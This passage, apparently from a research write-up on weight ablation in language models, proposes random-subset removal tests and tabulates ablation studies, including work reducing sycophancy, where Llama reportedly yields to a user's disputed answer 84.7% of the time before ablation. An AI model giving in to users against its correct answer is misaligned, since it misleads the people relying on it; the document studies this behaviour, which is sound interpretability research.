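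The behavioural results alone could come from separate mechanisms that vary together. The ablation also made the models less open to reliable corrections, which adds evidence that the two behaviours share some weights, but it doesn't show whether the same weights within the ablated set support both. Measuring sycophancy and acceptance of reliable corrections after each random removal could test this. If the same few weights support both, removals that reduce one behaviour more will also reduce the other more, whereas if different weights support them, some removals will damage one much more than the other.

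When a user disputed Llama's answer, the full ablation lowered the rate at which the model gave in by 36.1 percentage points. This effect is large enough for the spread across random subsets containing half the ablated weights to be informative. If damage is additive, the standard deviation across these subsets, before measurement noise, would be 18 points with one critical weight, 5.7 points with ten equally important weights and 1.7 points with 100.

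### The evidence compared

The table below lists the main studies by what they removed. The modular addition study is the only one in which researchers first picked out a group of neurons by its function and then removed increasingly large random parts of it.

| Study | Unit | Size of the set | Kind of removal | Result | Evidence on concentration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* | Weight | 1 | One weight alone | Mistral-7B fell from 80.3% to 25.6% on a science test | Concentrated, but the weight matters to the model as a whole |
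| *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* | Weight | Bands of the magnitude ranking | Each band as a whole | Lasting damage came only from a narrow top band | The number of important weights within the band is unknown |
| Orgad and colleagues | Weight | About 0.0005% to 0.001% of the model | Whole set, then ranges of layers | In Qwen2.5-14B, neither half of the layers reproduced the full effect | Strong interaction across layers; a few backups or many weights could explain it |
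| Shapira and colleagues | Weight | 1,000 | Whole set | Llama gave way 48.6% of the time, down from 84.7% | Unknown |
| Modular addition study (2025) | Neuron | Clusters, two of them with four neurons | Growing random parts of a cluster | Removing either of those two clusters barely changed accuracy | None for those clusters, because there was almost no damage |
| Brändle and colleagues | Output neuron | All the output neurons for a class | Growing random parts, with no selection by importance | Rough curves at low temperatures, smooth ones at high temperatures | Suggests more concentration at low temperatures |
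| Morcos and colleagues | Unit | Whole network | Growing random parts, with no selection | Accuracy fell faster in networks that had memorized their training data | Consistent with more units being in use |
| Bair and colleagues | Attention head | Five heads, chosen from the whole model | Random groups of all heads, then the top-ranked heads | Performance on the target task fell by up to 60% | Concentrated in heads; the number of important weights within them is unknown |
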